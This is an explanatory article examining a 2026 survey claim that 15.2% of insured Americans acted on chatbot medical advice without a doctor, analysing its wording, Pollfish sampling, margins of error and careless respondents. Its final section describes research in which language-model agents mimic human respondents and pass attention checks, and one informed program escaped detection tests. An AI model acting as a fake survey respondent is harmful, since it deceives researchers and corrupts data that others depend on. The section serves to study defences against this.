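# The Survey Finding That 15 Percent of Americans Acted on AI Medical Advice Without a Doctor

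## What the survey asked and what it found

In July 2026 the insurance website Insuranceopedia surveyed 1,250 American adults with health insurance. About 190 of them (15.2%) said they had skipped, delayed or sought medical treatment on an AI chatbot's advice without first consulting a doctor. The finding reached a wide public in August through *Nearly One-in-Six Americans Have Acted on AI Medical Advice*, a story from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire whose articles other publishers can reprint for free.

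That headline slightly overstates the result. The survey's figure of 15.2% is closer to one in seven (14.3%) than to one in six (16.7%). The headline also refers to "Americans," but everyone in the sample had insurance. The total includes people who sought care as well as people who stayed away from it, so it is not a count of patients who went without treatment.

### AI chatbots and health questions

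An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT; Google makes Gemini and Microsoft makes Copilot. Each runs on a language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly, and then train further to give useful replies. A chatbot writes a single answer rather than returning a list of pages as a search engine does. The person can then add a detail, such as that the pain is worse at night or that the patient is four years old, and get a new answer. The same program will interpret a rash, a blood test or a hospital bill.

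In late June 2026, just before Insuranceopedia's fieldwork, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 51% used AI chatbots. Of all respondents, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 25% used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, according to Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Polls by KFF, a health policy research organisation, suggest similar levels of health use. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, cites one in which 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and another in which 29% used chatbots for health information at least monthly. The monthly figure was 17% two years earlier, the trade publisher TechTarget reported.

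OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. That is nearly double the share KFF found over a full year, and differences in wording or sample would have to be large to explain the gap.

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that answers would take into account their test results, sleep and exercise. A small group got access first, and everyone else joined a waitlist. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. It also said the new product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a quarter of American adults use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms, which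 is hard to distinguish from diagnosis.

On 23 July, OpenAI began the general release of the feature to American users aged 18 and over. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. An Android version followed in November, still only for adults in the United States, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026).

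The survey's first results were published by 24 July, so few if any respondents can have acted on advice from the July version of ChatGPT Health. Nearly all of those who acted on AI advice must have used ordinary chatbots, which had only the information that patients typed or uploaded.

### The sponsor

Insuranceopedia calls itself an insurance education and comparison platform. *Insuranceopedia Review for 2025* (Robbins, 2025) reports that Darrel Pendry and Cory Janssen founded the site in 2014. Visitors can read explanations of insurance terms and compare quotes from more than 100 insurers, but they buy policies on the insurers' own websites. Insuranceopedia earns money from advertising, partnerships with insurers, and commissions when a visitor clicks through to an insurer or requests a quote.

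Robbins wrote this review for AutoInsurance.org, a competing comparison site, and it recommends that site, so its ratings of Insuranceopedia deserve little weight. Its description of the business model is more believable because it gives AutoInsurance.org no particular advantage.

A company that earns commissions on clicks needs people to find it. *We're Changing the Way People Buy Insurance*, a page from another competitor, Insurify, lists a vice president whose teams handle search ranking, content and outreach so that browsers, language models and potential customers can find the site. A survey with a striking result is a cheap way to get the same effect. A newswire picks it up, other outlets reprint the story, and the sponsor's name appears alongside the result.

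Insuranceopedia probably ran its poll for this reason, though this is an inference. The 15.2% figure could still be accurate, but the motive gives the sponsor a reason to highlight its most striking result and leave duller ones in the tables, so the published figures probably lean that way.

The commercial interest is less direct than it might look, though. According to Robbins, Insuranceopedia compared car, home and renters' insurance in 2025 but not health insurance, so it had no health plan to promote. The company also offers its own AI tool, PolicyAI, which helps customers find missing coverage and overpayments, so it isn't opposed to automated advice.

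### Who answered, and when the results appeared

Insuranceopedia surveyed 1,250 adults with health insurance, recruited through Pollfish, an online survey panel. They were covered by employer plans, marketplace plans (bought on government-run exchanges where individuals shop for insurance), private insurance, Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) or Medicare (which mainly serves people aged 65 and over). The survey did not include uninsured people, who have the clearest financial reason to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor.

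In late July, TechTarget's *Which AI chatbots do patients turn to for medical advice?* reported which chatbots survey respondents preferred, what they used AI for and why. A second article reported the 15.2% figure on a Wednesday in August, probably the 12th. Both articles describe a Pollfish survey of 1,250 American adults for Insuranceopedia, so they almost certainly draw on the same answers.

This account of the survey relies on these two press reports. Neither includes the questionnaire, the full tables, or the number of respondents in each age group, so some basic details are unclear, including the exact wording of the statement that the 190 people agreed to.

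### The main results

Almost 19% of respondents aged 35 to 44 had made a decision about treatment on a chatbot's advice without first consulting a doctor, which is above the average for the whole sample. The Daily Caller News Foundation gives no matching figure for other age groups, so it is unclear whether this is the highest. Pew Research Center found that using chatbots for health is most common among adults under 30, at 44%, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 and over. If acting on AI advice alone followed the same pattern, it would also be most common among the youngest adults, but it may peak later because people in their late thirties and early forties may face more decisions about treatment than people in their twenties.

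Among millennials, 26% said they would be likely to skip, postpone or seek treatment based on AI advice alone. Millennials are usually defined as people born between 1981 and 1996, so they were roughly 30 to 45 years old in 2026 and overlap heavily with the 35-to-44 group. The gap between 19% and 26% is weak evidence of future growth, because the 19% figure covers what people remember doing and the 26% figure covers what they imagine they would do. Some of the people in the second figure have presumably never faced that choice.

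Fewer respondents had acted on a chatbot's advice about money than about treatment. About 9% had paid, disputed or ignored a medical bill, and 8.9% had chosen or changed an insurance plan.

Respondents also named the chatbot they preferred for learning about their health insurance. The table shows the shares TechTarget reported, alongside shares recalculated among only the respondents who named one of the six listed products.

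| Preferred chatbot | Share of all respondents | Share of those naming one of these six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 28% | 44% |
| Gemini (Google) | 21.3% | 33% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 10% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 4% | 6% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3% | 4% |
| Grok (SpaceX) | 1.6% | 3% |

Fewer than 1% preferred Perplexity or some other tool, and 35% said they would never use AI to get information about their health or health insurance. The six products add up to 63.6%, and adding the 35% brings the total to 98.6%, so "never" seems to have been an option in the same question. If so, the percentages are shares of the whole sample, not just of AI users. ChatGPT's 28% would then be stronger than it first appears, because over a third of the sample had ruled out every product on the list.

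The ranking concerns questions about insurance, although TechTarget's headline is about medical advice. A person might well ask Copilot about a deductible at work and ChatGPT about a rash at home. The published results also do not connect the ranking to the 15.2%, so readers cannot tell how many of the roughly 190 people had acted on advice from ChatGPT.

Nearly 64% of Insuranceopedia's respondents named a preferred chatbot, although only 51% of adults had told Pew Research Center a few weeks earlier that they use one. Some respondents may have picked a familiar name without using any chatbot. The sample may also explain part of the gap, if insured adults who take surveys online are more comfortable with AI than Americans overall. If so, the sample would tend to raise the 15.2% figure too.

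### The chief executive's interpretation

Max Coupland, Insuranceopedia's chief executive, called acting on AI medical advice without a doctor a risky trend. He took the data to mean that "education or digital literacy don't make much difference" to who does it, and that "affordability, speed, and convenience are starting to outweigh professional advice".

The press reports contain no breakdown by education, so the claim about education has to be checked against other evidence. Pew found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. If acting on AI advice alone is equally common in both groups, at about 15%, then roughly a third of the graduates who use chatbots for health (15 out of 44) would have done so, compared with about two thirds of the less educated users (15 out of 23). Education would then make a large difference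 to what people do with the advice.

Coupland may instead have meant that, among people who already use chatbots for health, graduates and non-graduates are equally willing to act on the advice. This reading fits the full statement better, since it is about who takes the advice "a step further". But graduates would then be over-represented among those who acted, because they are much more likely to be users. The comparison is rough, because Pew surveyed all adults and Insuranceopedia only insured ones. Still, the gap in use that Pew measured is so wide that education has to matter either to who uses chatbots for health or to who acts on their advice.

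The remark about professional advice describes a change over time, which a single survey in a single month cannot measure. It is also hard to reconcile with Insuranceopedia's own results, in which about 85% of respondents did not report acting on AI advice alone and 35% would not use AI for health or insurance information at all. Other polling from the autumn is consistent with a more limited role for AI. Tanatarova cites an October Pew survey in which about 78% of Americans were open to AI translating medical information for patients, and says patients still want a trained human to make the diagnosis.

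Coupland's point about affordability is better supported, since a quarter of the respondents said they had turned to AI when they needed medical advice and could not afford a doctor. The KFF polls show that the share of people asking chatbots about health rose from 17% to 29% in two years, but many of those people may have gone on to see a doctor.

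## What the 15.2 percent counts

The 15.2% can include people who later saw a doctor. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes the group as people who reported "skipping, delaying, or seeking medical treatment" on AI advice without first consulting a doctor. Someone who rests a sore knee for a week because ChatGPT suggested it, and then makes an appointment, fits that description. Such delays may be common. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

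The newswire's headline also describes people as acting "without speaking to human", which is a stronger claim than the measure supports. Someone who asked a pharmacist, a nurse or a sister before deciding, but not a doctor, would still be counted in the 15.2%.

### Three acts in one figure

The 15.2% figure does not distinguish between a patient who goes to an emergency department because a chatbot said chest pain can mean a heart attack and a patient who stays at home because a chatbot said the pain was indigestion. Most readers of the headline will probably picture the patient at home.

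Counting people who sought treatment is also odd because treatment usually starts with seeing a doctor, so almost everyone who seeks it does so without consulting one first. People have always booked appointments because of something a relative told them or something they read. This group acted on something a chatbot told them, and a doctor still got involved.

The other terms are vague too. A delay could last one night or six months. "Treatment" could mean an operation, physiotherapy or a daily pill, so a patient who stopped taking a drug their doctor had prescribed might answer yes. "Seeking treatment" might include buying a supplement without telling a doctor.

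The three acts cover nearly every outcome of the decision. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor will then go, wait or stay away, and all three count if the person was following the chatbot's advice. People who asked a chatbot are left out only if they asked a doctor first or decided on other grounds. The 15.2% may therefore be close to the share of people who have used a chatbot to make this decision at all.

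Two better-documented polls fit that reading. Pew Research Center found that 15% of adults ever use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and KFF found that 16% had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. The similar percentages could be a coincidence, because the polls covered different groups and periods. If they are not, the survey mostly shows that people ask chatbots whether they need a doctor, which is less alarming than the headline.

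Chatbots can lead people to delay seeing a doctor or to see one sooner. Workplace Insight's *People are using AI tools to self-diagnose* describes a British survey commissioned by the insurer AXA Health. Of those who checked symptoms with language models, 59% had put off speaking to a health professional because the tool reassured them. But 37% of AI users said checking symptoms had made them more anxious, and anxiety presumably leads some people to see a doctor sooner.

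### How many people got less care

The people who skipped or delayed treatment are the worrying part of the 15.2%. Neither press report on the survey gives their number, but another survey allows a rough estimate.

In May 2026, eHealth (2026), an online health insurance marketplace, asked people who had used AI for medical advice what effect it had. It found that 73% said the information changed their decision to seek care, including 36% who said it led them not to get care. People who stayed away thus made up 36/73, or about 49%, of those whose decision changed. Applying that share to Insuranceopedia's figure gives:

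15.2% × 36/73 ≈ 7.5%

That would be about 94 of the 1,250 respondents, or one insured adult in 13. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the two companies' respondents divided in the same way.

Small changes to the arithmetic don't change the estimate much. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports all the answers to eHealth's question: 37% said the advice led them not to get care, 30% that it led them to get care, 6% that they changed something about care they were already receiving, and 27% that it changed nothing. The one-point difference from eHealth's 36% is probably due to rounding. Using 37% raises the estimate to 7.7%. Leaving out the 6%, who may not have skipped, delayed or sought any care, raises it to 8.4% (15.2 × 37/67).

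More seriously, the split may not apply to the 15.2% at all. People who sought care usually saw a doctor soon afterwards, so some may have told Insuranceopedia that they had not acted without one. If so, people who skipped or delayed care would make up more of the 15.2%, and 7.5% would be too low. But the answers EMARKETER lists do not include delay. Someone who waited two weeks and then went could have chosen "led me to get care" or "led me not to", depending on whether they remembered the visit or the wait.

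The two surveys also count people rather than decisions. One person may have skipped a visit about a rash in March and gone to a clinic about a cough in May, so the share who ever skipped or delayed a visit and the share who ever sought treatment can add up to more than 15.2%.

Without the survey's own split, the share who got less care could be anywhere from 0, if everyone in the group had only ever sought treatment, to 15.2%, if everyone had skipped or delayed it at least once. Both extremes are implausible, and a figure near zero is especially hard to believe because more of eHealth's respondents stayed away from care than went to get it.

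Getting less care also doesn't necessarily mean coming to harm. EMARKETER suggests that eHealth's result may mean chatbots are giving false reassurance or failing to flag serious symptoms. But chatbots could also produce this result by correctly telling people that a cold will pass by itself. A survey of patients can't distinguish between these explanations, because patients don't know what a doctor would have found.

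### From insured adults to all adults

Applying the result to all Americans requires an assumption about people without insurance. The share of all adults is a weighted average:

$$p_\text{all} = w_\text{insured} \times 15.2\% + w_\text{uninsured} \times p_\text{uninsured}$$

Each *w* is a group's share of the adult population, and each *p* is the share of that group that has acted on AI advice alone.

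The weights come from official statistics. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) reports that 25.4 million people aged 18 to 64 (12.6%) and 0.5 million people aged 65 and over (0.7%) were uninsured between February and June 2026, a total of 25.9 million adults. These percentages imply an adult population of about 267 million, so roughly 9.7% of adults were uninsured and 90.3% had some insurance.

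No survey has measured *p* for the uninsured with Insuranceopedia's question, but KFF's poll suggests some values to try. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, reports from KFF's data that 40% of uninsured adults had sought health information from AI, compared with 31% of insured adults. The gap seems to come mainly from mental health, where KFF found 30% for uninsured adults and 14% for insured adults. KFF found no difference by insurance status for physical health.

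| Assumption about uninsured adults | Share of uninsured who acted | Share of all adults who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as insured adults | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Higher in proportion to AI use for health generally (40 to 31) | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Higher in proportion to AI use for mental health (30 to 14) | 32.6% | 16.9% |

These assumptions change the total by less than two points, because the uninsured are a small part of the population. The highest one puts the total above one in six, which would make the headline's "nearly one-in-six Americans" about right, though by luck. At the extremes, the total would be 13.7% if no uninsured adult had ever acted on AI advice alone and 23.4% if all of them had.

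The ratios in the table are imprecise. KFF polled 1,343 adults, and if about a tenth were uninsured, the percentages for uninsured people are based on roughly 130 respondents. Those percentages also measure who asks AI about health, and uninsured people who ask may be more likely to act without a doctor. The Los Angeles Times' *About 1 in 3 Americans skipped medical care in recent months* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 20,000 people in which those without insurance were particularly likely to describe trouble with healthcare costs. Lower income may have the opposite effect, since Pew found that 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults.

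Leaving out the uninsured probably distorts the breakdown of what people did more than the total. People who must pay the whole bill have a harder time following a chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Uninsured people who acted on AI advice were probably more likely than insured ones to skip or delay treatment, so the 7.5% estimate is probably somewhat low for the country as a whole.

### The missing recall period

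Neither press report gives the time period the question covered. The newswire report describes people who "have previously made" such decisions, which suggests any time in the past, but that wording may be the reporter's rather than the survey's.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about 44 months before the survey. If the question meant "ever", and each person in the 15.2% acted once, with those occasions spread evenly over the 44 months, only about 0.35% of insured adults would have acted in a typical month. If the question covered only the past month, the monthly share would be 15.2%, more than 40 times as high. An "ever" figure also tends to rise with each new survey, even if the behaviour becomes no more frequent, because people who acted once in 2023 stay in the count.

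Other pollsters state the period. KFF asked about the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey that asked recent users whether AI advice had led them to skip a provider visit in the past 30 days. The Gallup question is much clearer because it covers one act and one month.

Pew Research Center's published questionnaires show that it asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. That small change matters because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the 2024 question and probably no to the 2026 one. The questionnaire also shows that Pew asked about health reasons only among the 1,919 respondents who used chatbots, though it reported the answers as shares of all adults. Comparable details for Insuranceopedia's survey would resolve much of the uncertainty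 about the 15.2%.

### Whether the advice caused the decision

Respondents judged for themselves whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice, and people are not always good at explaining their own decisions. Someone who dislikes doctors may ask ChatGPT about a mole, read that most moles are harmless, and stay home, as they would have anyway. That person could honestly report skipping treatment based on AI advice.

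eHealth's question is stricter on this point, because it asked whether the information *changed* the decision. The 27% who said it changed nothing could still have told Insuranceopedia that they acted on a chatbot's advice, if the advice confirmed what they already planned to do. Gallup's question is stricter still. Raynes and Maese interpret the answers as covering people who missed a provider they "otherwise would have seen", though respondents still had to guess what they would have done.

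Cost makes it harder to guess whether AI advice led someone to skip treatment. Some respondents told Insuranceopedia that they used AI because they could not afford a doctor. If one of them then went without treatment, the reason may have been the price rather than the chatbot's answer. Even among eHealth's insured respondents, 53% had avoided care because of cost in the past year. Some of the people in the 15.2% who skipped or delayed treatment would probably have done so without chatbots.

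The 15.2% may also be too low as a measure of AI's influence generally, though not as a measure of acting on chatbot advice. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and 55% of the recent users in Gallup's survey had got health information from AI built into web searches. Someone who skipped a doctor's visit after reading such a summary may remember it as a search and answer no to a question about chatbots. Overstated causation seems the larger problem for the headline, because it affects people who are already in the count.

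### What people did and what they expect to do

The survey's 26% figure for millennials reflects what they predicted they would do, so it isn't comparable to the 15.2%, which reflects reported past behavior. The newswire wrongly implies that the 26% had already acted by adding that almost 19% of people aged 35 to 44 reported "having done the same thing".

Forecasts of this kind often come out higher than reports of past behaviour. In a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 41% of AI users over 50 had already asked an AI tool a health question, while 62% said they were likely to do so in the next year. The higher number could mean that use is about to grow. It could equally mean that people say "likely" easily, because the answer commits them to nothing and they can imagine a minor complaint and sensible advice. When they actually fall ill, the symptom may be frightening, or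 a spouse may insist on a doctor.

Many of the millennials in the 26% have presumably acted on AI advice already and expect to do so again, so they would not add to the number of people who ever do. Only a second survey of the same people, a year or so later, could show how many of the others went on to act on AI advice.

Some polls combine acts and intentions in one percentage, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. TechTarget's *As patients rely on AI for medical advice, will bots replace care?* reports a survey by the consulting firm EY in which 56% had requested a medical service because of information from AI, or would consider doing so. Someone who has never asked a chatbot about health could be in that 56%. Insuranceopedia kept its two measures separate, so the 15.2% covers only what people say they have done.

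## How the respondents were found and what the margin of error covers

Insuranceopedia found its 1,250 respondents through Pollfish, a self-service survey platform owned by the marketing company Prodege. A client writes the questions, chooses what kind of people should answer them and pays for each completed response. Prices start at $0.95 a response, and general-population results arrive within a few hours, according to Pollfish's *3 Survey Data Quality Issues Sabotaging Your Research*. At that price, the survey would have cost Insuranceopedia about $1,200. Other publishers use Pollfish in the same way, including Testing.com, which surveyed 1,000 adults there in April 2026 for an article called *1 in 3 Americans Say AI Diagnosed a Health Problem*.

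### How Pollfish finds people

Respondents come from two sources, according to Prodege's *How the Pollfish Methodology works*. The first is Prodege's own rewards communities, such as Swagbucks and InboxDollars, whose members earn points for shopping, playing games and answering surveys, and exchange them for gift cards or discounts. The second is hundreds of outside apps and websites where Pollfish places surveys, which people answer in return for rewards such as an in-game bonus or a premium article.

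Prodege's *ESOMAR 37 Questions to Help Buyers of Online Samples* (2025), a set of answers to a market research association's standard questions, describes recruitment to its communities as "open to all" through advertising, social media, influencers and referrals from members. Members choose among several surveys after seeing how long each takes and what it pays. Prodege does not tell them the subject in advance, which is a strength here because AI enthusiasts could not pick this survey for its topic.

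Pollfish earlier said it recruited only inside apps, and it criticised panels that pay in points or cash. It argued that people on those panels take as many surveys as they can and that the quality of the data "plummets". Prodege now argues that its communities avoid much of this problem because members also do other things there. Clients who use the self-service platform choose their own sources, so Insuranceopedia's respondents could have come mostly from Swagbucks, mostly from phone games, or from a mixture. Neither press report on the survey gives the breakdown.

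Insuranceopedia needed respondents with health insurance. Pollfish lets clients filter on details that members have already given, or ask a screening question at the start. People who say they have no insurance lose the reward, which gives them a reason to lie. Prodege's *Screening Questions* advises against yes/no screeners because they can encourage people to answer yes "even if it's not entirely true", and recommends a list of plausible options instead. It is unclear how this survey screened people, but false answers about insurance probably had little effect on the results, since about nine in ten adults are insured. A yes/no format would distort the question behind the 15.2% more, because most honest answers to it are no, so more people could falsely answer yes.

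Pollfish acknowledges that the people who answer a general-population survey often do not reflect the population. A client can set quotas before launch, which close the survey to a group once enough of its members have answered. Afterwards, the client can weight the results to census figures for age and gender, so that answers from under-represented groups count for more. This weighting does not adjust for income, education or enthusiasm for technology. Neither press report mentions quotas or weights.

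Pollfish tries to remove bad answers. New members of Prodege's communities spend 14 days completing internal test surveys before they see a client's questions, and software gives each member a "Trust Score" that can later get them blocked. Other checks flag people who finish much too fast or tick the same option repeatedly, and "red herring" questions catch contradictions. In its earlier account, Pollfish said it threw out up to 30% of responses. That may or may not be reassuring, since a high rejection rate also means that many bad answers come in. The number removed from this survey is unreported.

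Prodege's *Learn the Pollfish Platform* advertises "ISO-certified" data, but the company told ESOMAR that it is not certified to ISO 20252, the quality framework the association asked about. Its data centres are certified to ISO 27001, a standard for information security that has no bearing on whether respondents tell the truth.

### How a random panel differs

Gallup recruits its panel by randomly selecting phone numbers and home addresses and inviting the people it reaches. People cannot sign up on their own to earn rewards. For the survey in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 5,660 panel members answered in late 2025, and Gallup weighted their answers to match government population figures.

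Gallup also mailed paper questionnaires to members without regular internet access. People who are offline do not use chatbots, and a panel recruited through apps and websites will rarely include them, so it will tend to overstate chatbot use.

Random panels also have a serious weakness, because most of the people invited never take part. In an earlier test, Pew Research Center used two panels recruited by address, with overall response rates of 5% and 4%. Those who agree may well be more patient, or more interested in public affairs, than those who refuse. But random panels have an important advantage, because a person cannot get into one by inventing an identity online.

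### Where the 2.8 points come from

The Daily Caller News Foundation gives the survey's margin of error as plus or minus 2.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The standard formula for a percentage *p* from a random sample of *n* people is:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the population's. About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Pollsters usually set *p* at 50%, which gives the widest margin, so that one number covers every question in the survey:

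$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1250}} \approx 2.8\%$$

For the 15.2% result itself, the margin is narrower:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.152 \times 0.848}{1250}} \approx 2.0\%$$

That gives a range of 13.2% to 17.2%, which includes both one in seven and one in six.

Estimates for age groups are much less precise. Six age bands would contain about 200 people each. If 200 respondents were aged 35 to 44, their 19% would have a margin of about 5.4 points, or a range of 13.6% to 24.4%. The average for the whole sample falls within that range.

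A fairer test compares that group with everyone else, since its members are also part of the average. On the same assumption, 38 of the 200 members (19%) had acted on AI advice alone, compared with 152 of the other 1,050 respondents (14.5%). The gap of 4.5 points is smaller than its 5.8-point margin of error, so it may be due to chance. At 19%, the group would have needed about 300 members for the gap to exceed its margin of error.

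Gallup reports a margin of 2.1 points for 5,660 people, while the simple formula gives 1.3. Presumably the difference arises because weighting makes some answers count more than others, which makes the results less stable. Insuranceopedia's 2.8-point margin matches the simple formula exactly, so Insuranceopedia either used no weights or left their effect out of the margin. If weighting had reduced this survey's precision as much as it seems to have reduced Gallup's, the margin around the 15.2% would be 3.2 points instead of 2.0.

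All these calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of insured adults, which they were not. Prodege says the method draws on "convenience sampling", which means asking whoever is easy to reach. The survey could not reach anyone who never opens the apps, and it had a good chance of reaching keen Swagbucks members. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt-In Samples* (2018) warns that, because people select themselves, such samples carry a substantial risk of not resembling the population, even though researchers have several techniques for adjusting them.

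A bigger sample would not solve this. With 100,000 respondents from the same sources, the formula would give a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, but the result could still be several points off. The formula also doesn't account for false answers.

### Careless and false answers

Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Pew's researchers call them bogus respondents and have been measuring them for years. In an early test, they made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

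Bogus respondents distort results most on questions about rare behaviour, because they tend to say yes. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero.

The same analysis covers a much more serious case, a December 2023 opt-in poll that made headlines by reporting that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A few weeks later, Pew asked 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel the same question. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

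Quotas and weights do not reliably fix the problem. Pew Research Center (2023) compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based samples. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way. Among opt-in respondents, 8% overall and 15% of those aged 18 to 29 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In the probability-based samples, 1% to 2% of all respondents did.

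A more recent test, and the most detailed, is Mercer's (2026) *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, which analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024 that included four trap questions. In the survey, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 9% to have received payments from a federal agency that closed in 1920, 8% to have served on a rare class of icebreaker and 6% to use a social network that Pew had made up. In total, 18% made at least one of these claims. Insincere respondents often pretend to be young, so Mercer thinks young adults are probably not unusually dishonest.

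Mercer found that checks for speeding and repeated answers, both of which Pollfish advertises, miss most bogus respondents. Questions about near-impossible behaviour work much better. Removing everyone who failed one of these trap questions cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. A screening system from the company CloudResearch cut it to 2%, but flagged nearly half of all respondents. Prodege lists CloudResearch among its partners, so Pollfish's sample may be cleaner than the ones Pew tested if Prodege uses that system and applied it to this survey.

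Another Insuranceopedia result resembles the pattern Pew describes, in that a rare behaviour seems to be concentrated among the young. More than 18% of respondents aged 18 to 24 said they had made a decision about a medical bill on a chatbot's advice, about twice the share in the whole sample. The higher share could also be real, since young adults use chatbots for health more than any other age group.

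A simple formula shows how far careless answers could move the 15.2%:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times (1-b) + b \times r$$

Here *b* is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and *r* is the share of careless respondents who say yes. Suppose 5% are careless and half of them say yes. They add 2.5 points to the result, and the true figure among everyone else is (15.2 − 2.5) / 0.95, or about 13.4%.

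| Careless respondents | True figure if a quarter of them say yes | True figure if half of them say yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14.7% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 9.1% |

If the survey asked a yes/no question, a reasonable guess is that half of careless respondents would say yes. People who fell for at least one of the four traps in Mercer's test said yes to about 1.8 of them on average, or 46%, though this is a little high because the group includes only people who said yes at least once. If Insuranceopedia gave people a list of actions and asked them to tick any they had taken, a quarter or less is more likely. Careless respondents hardly change the result if they say yes about as often as honest ones.

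The survey's own results limit how much careless answers could have inflated the 15% figure. Only 8.9% of respondents said they had chosen or changed an insurance plan on AI advice. If 18% of the sample were careless, as in Mercer's test, and half of them said yes to everything, they alone would have produced 9.0% on that question, slightly more than the survey's total. So either fewer respondents were careless or they said yes less often. A scenario near the top of the table seems most likely, which would make the true figure 13% or 14%.

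### Answers written by AI

Careless people are fairly easy to catch with the right questions, but software that takes surveys by itself may not be. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that reads each survey page and passes the questions to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model answers as an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so that they stay consistent. The program imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its replies one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

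Westwood ran the language model through 20 standard attention checks 300 times. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon, so Pew's space station question would not have caught it. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents each. That number is small mainly because the race was close. In Insuranceopedia's survey, 25 fake respondents who all said yes would raise a true figure of 13.5% to 15.2%. But there is no obvious motive for doing this, since someone running such programs for gift cards has no reason to care what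 the survey finds.

In *Reply to Westwood*, survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. To do damage on a real platform, the program would also have to open an account, build a believable history and pass checks on its device. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their letter. One co-author of the letter works for the survey platform Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. Rothschild also co-wrote *8 Ways Survey Research is Better with Organic Random Device Engagement*, which argues for sampling people inside apps and which Pollfish republished.

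The objection is still a good one, but it is probably a stronger defense of Pollfish's Swagbucks respondents than of those it reaches through phone games. A Swagbucks member has an account and has been through a two-week trial period, while someone who is shown a survey in the middle of a game may have much less history to check.

Estimates of how many respondents on real platforms are AI vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded study found text that was probably not human in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16% of responses from a 13th platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

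Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published the materials for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that humans rarely failed and AI programs often failed. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, which did not include Pollfish, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with the other five between about 9% and 20%.

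Some of those failures will be people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so they are not a direct count of programs. The tests caught every program whose designer didn't know what the tests were. A designer who knew all of them built a program that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for each survey, which paid $1. Pollfish's clients can pay as little as $0.95 for a response, so a program that expensive would lose money there, though running costs may fall.

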